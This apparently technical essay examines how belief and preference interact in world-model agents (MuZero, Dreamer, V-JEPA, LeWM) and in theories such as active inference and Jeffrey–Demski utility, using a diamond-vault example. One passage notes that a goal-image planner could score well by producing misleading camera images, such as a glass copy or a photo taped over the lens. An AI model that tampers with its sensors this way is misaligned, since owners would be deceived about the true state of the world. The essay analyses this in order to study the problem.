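*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how well MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the video game Breakout, then compared predicted rewards with real ones. The predictions became less accurate as the behaviour moved away from the policy that had gathered the training data. MuZero still played well, partly because its search concentrates on actions that its learned policy favours, where the model is more accurate. This is a fault in belief, since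 the reward function stayed the same and the forecasts were wrong. But the agent's earlier preferences contributed to it by determining which situations the model learned about.

DreamerV3 gives its encoder more to do. At each step its prediction loss is

L_pred = −ln p(x | z, h) − ln p(r | z, h) − ln p(c | z, h)

where x is the sensory input, r the reward and c a flag for whether the episode continues. Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. The total loss is L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep. The second term trains the dynamics predictor to forecast the encoder's latents, and the third trains the encoder to produce latents that are easier to forecast. The reward gradient still enters the encoder, but so does a gradient from the image. A ruby in plain view therefore has a good chance of staying in the latents. A difference of a few pixels, such as that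 between a diamond and a glass copy, adds little to the reconstruction error and may still vanish.

Hafner and colleagues blocked each gradient in turn on 14 tasks and found that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on reconstruction rather than on reward and value prediction. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reported more mixed results for its predecessor, DreamerV2, where blocking the reward gradient raised scores on 15 games, lowered them on 22 and left 18 tied. The paper suggests that latents less specific to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

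Dreamer 4, the latest version, keeps reward out of its encoder altogether. In the first phase of training, the encoder learns to reconstruct video frames with patches missing, and its weights then stay fixed. A transformer learns to predict the encoder's future vectors. The second phase continues that training and adds a loss for predicting actions and rewards up to eight steps ahead:

−Σ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ)

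In the third phase the transformer's weights are fixed too, and only the policy and value heads learn.

| Model | What trains the encoder | What the reward gradient reaches |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy prediction | The whole model |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, reward prediction and predictability | The whole world model |
| Dreamer 4 | Reconstruction | The transformer, in the second phase |

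Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 only on recordings of the game Minecraft, then ran it in the game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond without practising in the game.

### When the owner starts to care about the ruby

Suppose the system is like MuZero, and the owner decides that the ruby is also worth 10 a day. Visitors now pay a fee worth 1. In her recordings, the ruby was inside on 80% of the days when the diamond was. She fits a new reward head to the old latents. Because they represent the diamond being inside as a single state, with or without the ruby, the most accurate head always assigns that state 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18.

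With both stones inside, the system now compares 18 for keeping the vault shut with 18 + 1 = 19 for opening it, so it lets the visitors in. The true figures are 20 and 10 + 5 + 1 = 16. No other head would help, so the owner also has to retrain the encoder. She has to change what the system can believe before she can change what it prefers. With Dreamer 4's encoder, a new head is more likely to be enough.

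The definition of error determines whether the old model was already wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) measures model error by its effect on planning, not by statistical fit. By that measure, the model had no error until the owner began to value the ruby, so a change in her preferences made its beliefs wrong. Under a statistical definition, the model's failure to represent the ruby was an error all along. In either case, a flexible probe for the ruby can show whether a new head may be enough.

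### Learning to predict luck

Reward can also distort the predictions that a model does make. Designers usually train a model for accuracy and a policy for reward, and the policy may then seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, tried to solve this by training both on one objective. Let p(τ) be the real probability of a trajectory τ under some policy, and R(τ) its total reward, which must be positive. The model that does best on their objective gives each trajectory the probability

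q*(τ) = p(τ) × R(τ) / Σ p(τ′) × R(τ′)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. This model isn't accurate in a random environment, because it favours trajectories with high rewards.

Suppose the system can leave the vault unguarded, in which case the diamond survives with probability 0.5. The total reward is 9 if it survives and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. The fitted model therefore assigns survival a probability of (0.5 × 9) / 5 = 0.9. Using this model with the ordinary rewards, the system calculates that leaving the vault unguarded is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. It will choose this over a guard who would guarantee a reward of 6, even though leaving the vault unguarded is really worth only 5.

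Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this mistake by changing the reward too. For a single decision, ignoring discounting, their adjusted reward is ln R + ln(p / q). This equals ln 9 + ln(0.5 / 0.9) = ln 5 if the diamond survives, and ln 1 + ln(0.5 / 0.1) = ln 5 if a thief takes it. Hiring the guard is worth ln 6, so the system hires the guard.

The adjusted reward is the same whether or not the diamond survives, so the preference between those outcomes is now entirely in the probabilities. An observer can similarly replace one pair of probabilities and utilities with another that predicts the same choices. The model's belief is false, but it works when paired with the adjusted reward. It stops working when an engineer combines the model with an ordinary reward function. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, an earlier method that left out the logarithm favoured risky plans for their own sake.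 The guarantee for their own method holds only if a classifier is as good as possible at telling real events from imagined ones, which is how it estimates p / q when p is unknown.

An agent can also become optimistic by learning from successes. *Learning from Failures* (2026) gives the policy that results from imitating only successful attempts:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π is the original policy, Q(s, a) is the probability of success after action a, and V(s) is the overall probability of success. On its own, this rule changes the policy only slightly. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) applies it to two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that initially chose them equally often now picks the better one 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005.

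The same selection causes errors when it affects predictions of what the world will do. In every successful recording of the unguarded vault, the diamond survived. A model trained only on those recordings will predict survival with certainty, although the real probability is 0.5.

Something similar happens when a designer trains a policy on recordings labelled with their total reward and then asks it for a high total. If she asks for 9, every matching recording shows an unguarded vault, so the policy leaves the vault unguarded and averages 5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) proposes grouping the recordings by features that don't depend on luck in the environment, and labelling each recording with its group's average total. Recordings of unguarded vaults are then labelled 5 and those of guarded vaults 6, so the policy guards the vault when asked for the highest total. *Dichotomy of Control*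 (2022) warns that conditioning on a learned latent summary of the future, instead of the total reward, doesn't help if the summary still contains events the agent can't control.

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) provides a way to detect this optimism by splitting the total reward into the average for the agent's policy, the contribution of the agent's choices and the contribution of chance. If the system guards the vault half the time, its average is 5.5. Choosing not to guard contributes −0.5. The diamond's survival then contributes 4, for a total of 9, while a theft contributes −4, for a total of 1. The contributions of chance average zero under the true probabilities but 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2 under the optimistic model, which is the amount by which that model overvalues the gamble.

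Dreamer 4's training included a precaution against a world model that predicts success too often. In the second phase, half of the training sequences showed a player accomplishing a task, and half were a uniform sample. The policy was trained to imitate the first half, but video prediction was trained only on the second, "to avoid optimistic generations". If an attempt works 20% of the time in the uniform sample and always in the selected one, training on equal numbers of attempts from each would teach the model a success rate of 60%.

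In all these cases the prediction is false, so the error is in belief, even though a preference caused it. An experimenter can confirm this by fixing the action and comparing how often the model predicts success with how often the action succeeds.

### Goals as distances

Designers can train a world model without any reward. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that learns from video by predicting vectors for the missing parts instead of their pixels. To control a robot arm, its developers kept the encoder E fixed and trained a predictor P on about 62 hours of robot video, which included failures and had no task or reward labels. The loss was the difference between each predicted vector and the encoder's vector for the next image, plus a similar term for predictions two steps ahead.

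Preference enters only at the end. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a) − E(goal picture)‖₁

This is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' components. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When users also supplied two intermediate pictures, it moved the cup to a new place in 80% of trials and the box in 65%. In one test, the action with the lowest distance moved the arm only about half as far as the correct one, though this matters less for a robot that replans after every step.

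Later models keep this method. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales the predictor up to 8 billion parameters and plans towards the vector that encodes a picture of the goal. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, succeeded in 86.1% of simulated arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a better predictor raised its success rate to 58.3%, so part of the shortfall came from prediction, which is the belief side of the system.

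If the owner of a security system sets its goal with a photograph of her diamond on its pedestal, a glass copy of the diamond may match the photograph almost perfectly, and so may a print of the photograph taped over the camera lens. The system computes its score from latents, but these encode what an image looks like, so it has much the same incentive to produce misleading camera images as a system that scores observations directly.

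The distance also sets trade-offs that nobody chose. Suppose the first latent measures how far the lighting differs from the goal picture, and the second measures how far the diamond is from its pedestal. The goal is (0, 0). One plan leads to (1, 0), with the diamond in place and the light slightly wrong, and another leads to (0, 2), with the light right and the diamond moved. The distances are 1 and 2, so the system picks the first plan. Multiplying the first latent by ten and adjusting the predictor to match leaves every forecast of the world the same, but the plans now lead to (10, 0) and (0, 2), so the system picks the second plan and moves the diamond.

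This happens because the distance doesn't meet the condition under which a utility function stays the same when the encoding changes. Rotating the encoding preserves ordinary straight-line distances but can change the L1 distances that V-JEPA 2 uses. For example, the points (1, 1) and (0, 1.8) have L1 distances of 2 and 1.8 from the origin. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes these distances to about 1.41 and 2.55, which reverses their order.

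### Plans that score well and fail

TwoRoom is a simple test of such goals. A dot has to travel from one room to another through a doorway, and the camera shows its exact position. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small joint-embedding model from 2026, does badly when the goal is far away. Singh (2026) found out why in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* by comparing distances between latents with distances in the rooms. The average latent distance rose from 15.9 for nearby positions to 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. A planner could therefore improve its score by moving away from the goal. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, the dot ended up farther from the goal than it started.

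The latents did contain the dot's position, which a linear probe recovered almost exactly. Singh then kept the model unchanged and replaced only the score. Using the distance between decoded positions raised success on far goals from 26% to 88%. Using a small network that estimated how many steps apart two images were raised it to 98%, although that network was worse at estimating distance in space. The network did better because its estimates were 24% larger for pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall, whereas the original score gave distances 4% smaller for those pairs.

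Better prediction didn't reliably lead to better planning. Of the models Singh compared, the one with the largest one-step prediction error reached 80% of far goals, and the one with the smallest reached 26%. A model with an error in between reached only 14%, which doesn't fit the inverse relationship Singh describes. Each percentage is based on 50 attempts, and the comparison used one environment and one training run per model.

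In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the fault is in belief. They replaced LeWM's predictor with the simulator, so the planner knew exactly what each plan would lead to, and left the score unchanged. They also tried a new score, for which they linked each training image's latent to its near neighbours and measured the shortest path through these links. The table gives success rates for 100 pairs of starts and goals in each task. In Cube a robot arm moves a block, and in PushT the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

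| Task and steps to the goal | Original | Perfect predictions only | New score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |

In TwoRoom, the fault was almost entirely in preference. The planner correctly predicted where its plans would lead but still selected bad ones. In the other two tasks, belief and preference were both at fault, and fixing both helped much more than fixing either alone.

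You and colleagues tested whether the new score works just by keeping the planner away from strange latents, where the predictor makes errors that a search can exploit. They tried a version that had the same penalty for strange latents but measured straight lines between the training images. On the far TwoRoom goals, over a larger set of trials, this version succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 27% for the original score and 95% for the full method. Searching four times as many plans with the original score added at most 3.2 percentage points in any task. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) reports the same kind of fault in two other navigation tasks, where the raw distance can favour a position that looks similar but is on the wrong side of a wall. The measurement used rendered images, so prediction errors played no part.

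In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models rank plans. From each of 64 starting positions per task, they ran 300 action sequences in a simulator. They scored each sequence twice, once using the latent the model predicted and once using the latent of the real result, and compared both rankings with the physical distance from the goal. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. For LeWM on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the correlation was 0.464 with predicted results and 0.975 with real ones, so most of the error was in belief. On PushT it rose from 0.193 to 0.631, which leaves some error in the score or the encoder. On Cube it was near zero both times. *PhyLatent* (2026) makes the same comparison for individual decisions in failed Cube attempts.

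The Cube result could mean that the encoder loses information about the block or that the distance fails to use information the encoder keeps. Experiments by You and colleagues support the second explanation for at least part of the failure, since a new score on the same kind of latents roughly doubled success when predictions were perfect. The encoder may cause the remaining failures. You and colleagues suggest that it may give almost the same vector to a gripper holding the block and one a few millimetres away that can't lift it.

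Prediction error alone is a very poor guide to whether a world model's latents are useful for reaching goals. Min and colleagues describe a version of LeWM without the part of its loss that keeps latents spread out. The latents collapsed towards a single point, the prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, and success fell on every task. If every situation has the same vector, the model always predicts the next vector correctly, but the distance to any goal is zero, so every goal appears to be met.

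### Repairs that belong to both sides

Belief and preference can also interact in ways that a single replacement doesn't reveal. When Singh tried the same repairs on the weights released by LeWM's developers, the simple position score reached 70% of far goals. The learned score had done better than the position score on the other model, but Singh had trained it only on latents of real images, while the planner used it on predicted ones. This model's predictions strayed further from real latents, and the score's error was 74% higher on predicted latents than on real ones. Training a new version on both kinds cut that difference to 11%, but even this version reached only 34% of far goals. A score can therefore be accurate for real situations but wrong for the predicted ones that the agent uses to choose its actions.

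An encoder is harder to separate from the score computed from its output than a predictor is. Multiplying a latent by ten has the same effect on a straight-line distance as giving its squared difference a hundred times the weight. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, observe that a network can encode an object's position accurately while that position barely affects the distance. They train the encoder so that distances between latents correlate with distances between the states that matter for the task, and planning improves. But retraining may also change what the model predicts, so the improvement doesn't show which part caused the problem. Singh's repairs, and those of You and colleagues, leave every prediction unchanged, so their results can attribute the problem to preference.

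Hu and colleagues' method also requires someone to decide before training which states matter. That puts a preference back into the encoder, and anything the designers leave off the list, such as the ruby, may have almost no effect on the distance.

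## Theories that merge belief and preference

An engineer can tell whether a planner's predictor or its score is at fault only if the two are separate. Some theories of rational agency don't start with that separation. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, represents an agent's goals as probabilities. Demski, following Jeffrey, assigns values to the same propositions that the agent has beliefs about, without using a utility function over complete worlds. Philosophers have also debated whether, in a rational person, wanting something amounts to believing that it would be good.

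### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference describes perception, learning and action as ways of reducing one quantity, free energy, which is roughly a measure of prediction error. Much of its appeal is that the same mathematics covers what an agent believes and what it does, and that the agent explores without a separate exploration bonus.

The agent's goal is a probability distribution P*, which gives a high probability to the states the agent wants to be in. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, define the expected free energy of a plan at a future time step as

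G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

- Risk is D(Q ‖ P*), where Q is the agent's forecast of its state under the plan and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its next observation even if it knew the state.
- Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about the effects of its actions and about how states produce observations.

The agent adds up G over the steps of each plan and favours plans with a low total.

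Suppose the vault system can see whether the diamond is inside and already knows what its actions do. Ambiguity and novelty are then zero, and only risk matters. The system has three plans for the night:

| Plan | Chance that the diamond stays inside | Risk if P*(inside) = 0.9 | Risk if P*(inside) = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vault open | 0.6 | 0.31 | 2.09 |
| Lock the vault | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
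| Seal the vault in concrete | 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

If the preferred probability that the diamond is inside is 0.9, the system locks the vault but doesn't seal it, even though sealing it would make theft impossible. This is because risk is lowest when the forecast matches P*, which here includes a 0.1 probability of losing the diamond. If the preferred probability is 0.999, the system seals the vault.

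An expected utility maximiser whose utilities were the logarithms of these probabilities would seal the vault in both cases. Risk gives a different answer because it also rewards uncertainty in the forecast. For the locked vault, this reward is 0.20 nats, which equals the information the system expects to gain by seeing how the night ended. The system therefore tolerates a possible theft partly because the outcome would be informative. Cooper and Velasquez analyse this curiosity.

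The agent also represents its choice of plan as a belief. Before any observations bear on the plans, it assigns each one a probability proportional to e^(−G). With the softer preference, the probabilities are about 28% for leaving the vault open, 38% for locking it and 34% for sealing it.

A designer who already has a utility function can turn it into a preferred distribution by making P* proportional to e^(utility). Utilities of 10 for "inside" and 0 for "gone" become preferred probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.00005. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preferred distribution is effectively the same as designing a reward function.

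### Hard, soft and shaped goals

Torresan and colleagues tested how the form of P* affects an agent that has to learn its environment. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves, without knowing in advance what each move did. A hard goal put nearly all the preferred probability on one square. A soft goal spread it according to distance from that square. Some agents also had shaped goals, which used a different preferred distribution at each time step so that the sequence traced a route to the corner. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

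Every agent with hard, shaped goals reached the corner from the eighth episode onwards. Agents with soft, shaped goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, success rates dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. However, the unshaped agents found all six routes to the corner and learned more about the effects of their moves, while the shaped agents kept to one route. The grid is tiny, and the shaped agents had an advantage because their goals contained the route. But the experiment shows one way an agent's preferences influence its beliefs, by determining what it observes.

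Belief also influenced preference, with less welcome results. Without shaping, some failing plans scored better than successful ones because the agents knew so little about them. Suppose P* gives 0.92 to the corner and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A plan that will certainly reach the corner on its fourth move spends three steps on other squares, each with a risk of 4.61, so its total risk is about 13.9. If an agent has no idea where a plan leads and gives each square a probability of 1/9 at every step, its ignorance counts as partial success, and the risk is only 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total.

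Torresan and colleagues point out that this gives the agents an extra reason to explore, and that trying the plan removes their ignorance about it. Their agents mostly reached the corner anyway, because they chose the move with the highest total probability across all plans rather than following the top-ranked plan. The owner of a security system might still object if it ranked an unfamiliar plan above one known to work.

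### Whether the preferred distribution is a belief

If evidence revised P* as it revises an ordinary belief, signs of a theft would make the system want the diamond less. The same would happen if the system's utilities were the logarithms of its probabilities. Active inference agents avoid this because their designers specify P* in advance and evidence about the vault doesn't revise it. Torresan and colleagues leave open how an agent might learn its preferences.

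Champion, Bowman and colleagues argue in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the preferred distribution isn't part of the agent's world model. They call it a target distribution, to distinguish it from the forecast. They also prove that if the target and the world model have the same account of how states produce observations and of what each observation implies about the state, they must also start from the same probabilities for states. For comparison, two reasoners who interpret a camera identically but start from different probabilities will usually draw different conclusions from an image. An agent whose target and world model matched in this way could want only what it already expected. Champion and colleagues find this problem in some older presentations of active inference, but not in recent ones.

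The preferred distribution P* has the mathematical form of a belief, so the agent can compare it with a forecast, but the agent uses it as a utility function. Replacing the agent's beliefs about the vault does not change P*.

Preference is more closely tied to the world model when a designer defines preferences over observations instead of states. Champion and colleagues compare four formulas for expected free energy that theorists have treated as versions of one quantity. The first adds ambiguity to risk over states, and the second adds ambiguity to risk over observations. The third is the negative sum of expected information gain and the average log-probability of the preferred observations, and the fourth combines entropy with a term called expected energy. All four can be derived from one definition only if the target uses the same model of the sensors as the forecast, which restricts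 what the agent can prefer to observe.

In their example, adapted to the vault, the camera shows a diamond 60% of the time when it is inside and 40% of the time when it is gone. The designer wants the camera to show a diamond 80% of the time. If x is the preferred probability that the diamond is inside, then

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

so x = 2, which isn't a probability. No preference about the diamond matches the designer's preference about the images.

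Even a permissible preference about images can change its meaning when the camera changes. If the designer asks for a diamond in 58% of images, x is 0.9. If she then installs a better camera, which shows a diamond 90% of the time when the diamond is inside and 10% of the time when it is gone, the same 58% corresponds to x = 0.6. The better camera has weakened the system's preference for keeping the diamond.

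The four formulas coincide if every observation identifies the state. Otherwise, according to Champion and colleagues, only the formula with risk over states can be derived from the assumption that the agent aims to reach its preferred states, and two of the other formulas don't follow from that formula. Starting from the formula with risk over observations connects all four, but only intuition supports that choice. Champion and colleagues accept that working agents can use either formula. They consider preferences over states safer when a designer needs preferences over both states and observations, but warn that the latents of a deep network may be too entangled for anyone to specify preferences over them. Hibbard left much the same difficulty to his matching algorithm.

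### Goals as models

*On Goal-Models*, an essay inspired by this tradition, proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models, which are the same kind of thing as world models except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. The essay calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A typical utility function scores any possible world using a few simple features. An architect with a cathedral in mind, by contrast, knows how its parts should fit together, but may have no idea how to score every other building, or whether a 60% chance of one cathedral is better than a 30% chance of another.

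A reader of the essay suggested that goal-models could help with ontological crises. Unlike a table of utilities, a goal-model can represent how the parts of a goal support one another. An agent can then use those connections to repair the goal when one part turns out not to exist. In Demski's ghost-fearing society, for example, people might stay honest because they see that honesty also supports friendship and trade.

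The proposal's weakness is that agents often have to compare probabilities. The vault system must decide whether a cheap lock is good enough or whether to pay for a guard, and it can't decide that just from knowing what a perfect night looks like. The essay compares pursuing a nearby goal to steering a rocket, which only needs continual corrections. But it accepts that a student who wants to run a large company has to choose between plans according to how likely they are to succeed. It suggests that the standards for such choices come from people's efforts to maintain their identities, such as "I'm successful". The essay calls this idea inchoate, and doesn't explain how much risk of failure an identity makes acceptable.

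### Values without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski objects to what he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the world, and its utility function assigns each description a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. If the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to contain a procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. A new theory of physics could leave that function without inputs.

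Jeffrey's theory starts from propositions the agent can think about. Its central assumption about preference is the averaging axiom, which applies when two propositions A and B can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, "A or B" must rank between them. If the agent is indifferent between them, "A or B" must rank equally with both. Together with Bolker's other axioms, this leads to Jeffrey's averaging formula for utilities.

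The agent can therefore have a utility for "the diamond is inside" without having one for any complete world. Complete worlds need not exist, because Bolker assumes that every proposition can be divided further. Propositions about quarks are no more basic than propositions about tables and chairs. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

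This seems to make it easier to change ontologies. When the owner learns to distinguish natural diamonds from synthetic ones, the proposition "the diamond is inside" remains in her ontology with the same value, so she doesn't need to map new states to old ones. De Blanc's temperature agent could likewise keep valuing "the room is warm" after abandoning its theory of atoms.

But, as in Dietrich's theory, the old value limits the values of the two new propositions without determining them. The axiom also doesn't help with the burglar who turns out not to exist, because the averaging formula divides by a proposition's probability, which leaves the utility undefined when that probability is zero.

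Demski also argues that an agent can calculate expected utilities without being able to calculate the utility of every complete history. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never presses it. No program can calculate the utility of a complete history in which nobody presses the button, because however many days it checks, a press might still come later. But the agent can start with a probability of one half that it will never press the button, and spread the other half over the coming days, giving 1/4 to the first, 1/8 to the second and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and about −7.8 after three. The agent can update these numbers easily, and they give it a good reason to press the button at once.

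### Kosoy's objections

In a review below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy agrees that ontology is a problem for utility functions, but thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions, explain how observations change their values, and prove something useful about how the resulting agent behaves.

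Jeffrey's theory partly answers the question about observations. When an agent learns E, it can value A as it previously valued "A and E", with an adjustment to the zero of the scale. But this works only if the agent already had a value for "A and E". An agent that has just invented the concept of a synthetic diamond needs help valuing it, but has no earlier value to use.

Kosoy also argues that the framework isn't necessary. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which replaces ordinary expected values with more cautious ones, addresses the ontology problem and keeps a utility function, although it restricts which preferences an agent can have. Her model in which every hypothesis maps to one fixed ontology keeps a utility function too.

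She doubts that anyone needs utilities that a computer can't calculate, and gives an example in which the expectations are uncomputable under Jeffrey's approach too. Someone chooses a computer program at random and presses the button on day n only if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate this process one day at a time. But calculating the probability that the button is ever pressed requires the probability that a random program halts, which no computer can calculate. Demski replies that he wants a theory broad enough to allow preferences that people may really have. That is a good reason to allow such preferences, but it doesn't make the expectations computable.

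Demski prefers to build on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computing power. An agent's expectations behave like prices in a market, and the main requirement is that no trader using a feasible strategy can exploit them without limit. Utility is then one more uncertain quantity with a price, with no function behind it. A serious problem, which Demski acknowledges, is that if waiting brings some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later. This would not be incoherent under the theory. He treats it as an alignment problem, because the people who built the agent would want to tell it to press the button.

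Some of the post's readers compared the framework with their own experience. One said he estimates how likely each consequence is and how good it would be, then combines the two. Another found no such division in himself. He imagined discovering that a video game he had expected to bore his friend would let them solve problems together. To him this felt like learning which events he could bring about, not like changing what they were worth. His example fits the ordinary view better than he suggested, because his beliefs about the game change while the value of solving problems with a friend stays the same.

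### Desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis described a case in which a belief seems to motivate someone as a desire would. A member of a hiring committee likes one candidate and dislikes the other, but votes for the one she dislikes, who is the better philosopher, because she believes that hiring the better philosopher would be good. Lewis, who followed David Hume in treating beliefs and desires as different kinds of state, argued that some desires are warm and others cold, and that she acts on a cold one.

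An opponent could say that in a rational person the cold desire always matches the belief. Let Å be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. The desire-as-belief thesis is that

U(A) = P(Å)

for every proposition A, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If this were right, an agent's probabilities would determine its preferences, and a complete description of what it believed would include everything it wanted. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) notes that people on many sides of moral philosophy might welcome the thesis. Å could mean that A is objectively good, or only that A would satisfy the agent's considered desires.

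Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with decision theory. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain both his original proof of 1988 and a simpler one from 1996. The simpler proof needs these premises:

- The thesis is true of every rational agent, before and after it learns something, and Å is the same proposition throughout.
- When an agent learns E, its new probability for any proposition is its old probability given E.
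- Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This premise is called Invariance.

Suppose an agent learns A. By Invariance, U(A) stays the same, so by the thesis P(Å) must stay the same too. But the new probability of Å is P(Å | A). Therefore P(Å | A) = P(Å), which means A and Å are independent.

Learning can destroy this independence. Suppose the vault's owner suspects that her diamond rightfully belongs to a museum. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to the diamond being in her vault (A) and, independently, 0.5 to its being good that it is there (Å). Each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A reliable adviser tells her that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out one combination and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Now P(Å) is 2/3, but P(Å | A) is 1/2. The thesis and Invariance together require them to be equal, so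 she can't satisfy both premises and learn from her adviser in the standard way. Hájek and Pettit add that weakening the thesis to near-equality or proportionality doesn't avoid the problem, because the gap can be large.

### Replies to Lewis

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects Invariance. Jeffrey measures the desirability of a proposition as the value of the news that it is true, and this news is worth little if the agent already believes it. A proposition that is certain to be true has a fixed value, normally zero. Suppose the diamond being inside is worth 10 more than its being gone. If the owner gives "inside" a probability of 0.5, "inside" has a news value of 5 and "gone" has −5. At a probability of 0.9, the values are 1 and −9, and at certainty "inside" is worth 0.

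Both propositions' values have changed, but they still differ by 10. The owner's preferences therefore haven't changed, according to the test of swapping beliefs and comparing the differences between outcomes. This is a strong case against Invariance as a general rule about Jeffrey's utilities. But it has an odd consequence for the thesis that desire equals belief in goodness, because the owner must then become less confident that the diamond's safety is good as she becomes more confident that it is safe. The paper accepts this and attributes it to how the scale represents goodness, since the ranking of possible worlds stays the same.

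Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that the value of a fully specified possibility can't depend on his beliefs. Such a possibility specifies every relevant detail, including what is good. If pain were the only good thing in it and everyone were about to suffer forever, he would have to rate it highly, even though he doesn't believe that pain is good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that nobody has to accept propositions of that kind. It describes a framework by Bradley and List in which each possibility is a pair, made up of the facts and how good those facts are. Propositions about facts have matching propositions about how good those facts are, but there are no further propositions about the goodness of those matching propositions.

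Without Invariance, Lewis's proof fails, but the same paper offers a simpler objection to the thesis. Ann and Bob have fallen off a boat. Their friend is almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and thinks saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. If desire equals a probability, the probability that it would be good to save both would have to be nearly 2. With six friends in the water, the probability that it would be good to save any one of them could be at most about 1/6. The thesis fails here because it allows only two levels of goodness.

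Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a version without this fault. A rational person wants something to the degree of its expected goodness:

U(A) = Σ g × P(A is good to degree g)

Saving Ann can then be worth 1 and saving both friends 2, with the agent nearly certain of each value. Broome argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept it. It therefore leaves open whether desires are beliefs and requires only that the two match.

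Hájek and Pettit keep the original equation but let Å vary with the agent's state of mind. Lewis's proof needs the same Å before and after the agent learns something, so it no longer applies. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, because one can find a proposition whose probability matches almost any desire, but nothing makes that proposition about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that some established ethical theories already make the meaning of "good" depend on the speaker's state of mind, so the move isn't a trick on those theories. But it weakens the thesis, because a belief whose content changes with every piece of evidence can't be a stable record of what someone values.

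Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also rejects the proof, arguing that one of its essential assumptions is false by principles Lewis himself accepted.

### Changing one's mind about the facts alone

Suppose the owner learns that the stone in her vault is glass and that her diamond has been at the bank all along. A theory that merges belief and preference has to explain why her worry shifts from the vault to the bank while her desire for the diamond to be safe stays the same.

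An active inference agent can handle this if its preferred distribution, P*, is over states such as "the real diamond is safe". Its forecasts change while P* stays the same. If the designer instead defined P* over the states "stone in the vault" and "vault empty", the agent will go on guarding the glass. It would need a rule for translating P* to a new set of states, and minimising free energy doesn't provide one.

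In Jeffrey's framework, "the stone stays in the vault" loses value because it no longer implies that the diamond is probably safe. Calling this a change of belief alone requires choosing propositions whose values, or differences in value, count as fixed. Bolker assumes that every proposition can be divided further, so there is no final level at which values stop depending on beliefs. The owner's preferences don't determine the choice either, since more than one pair of probabilities and utilities fits them. Logical induction has a similar gap, because a price can move when beliefs change or when values change, and nothing in the market separates the two.

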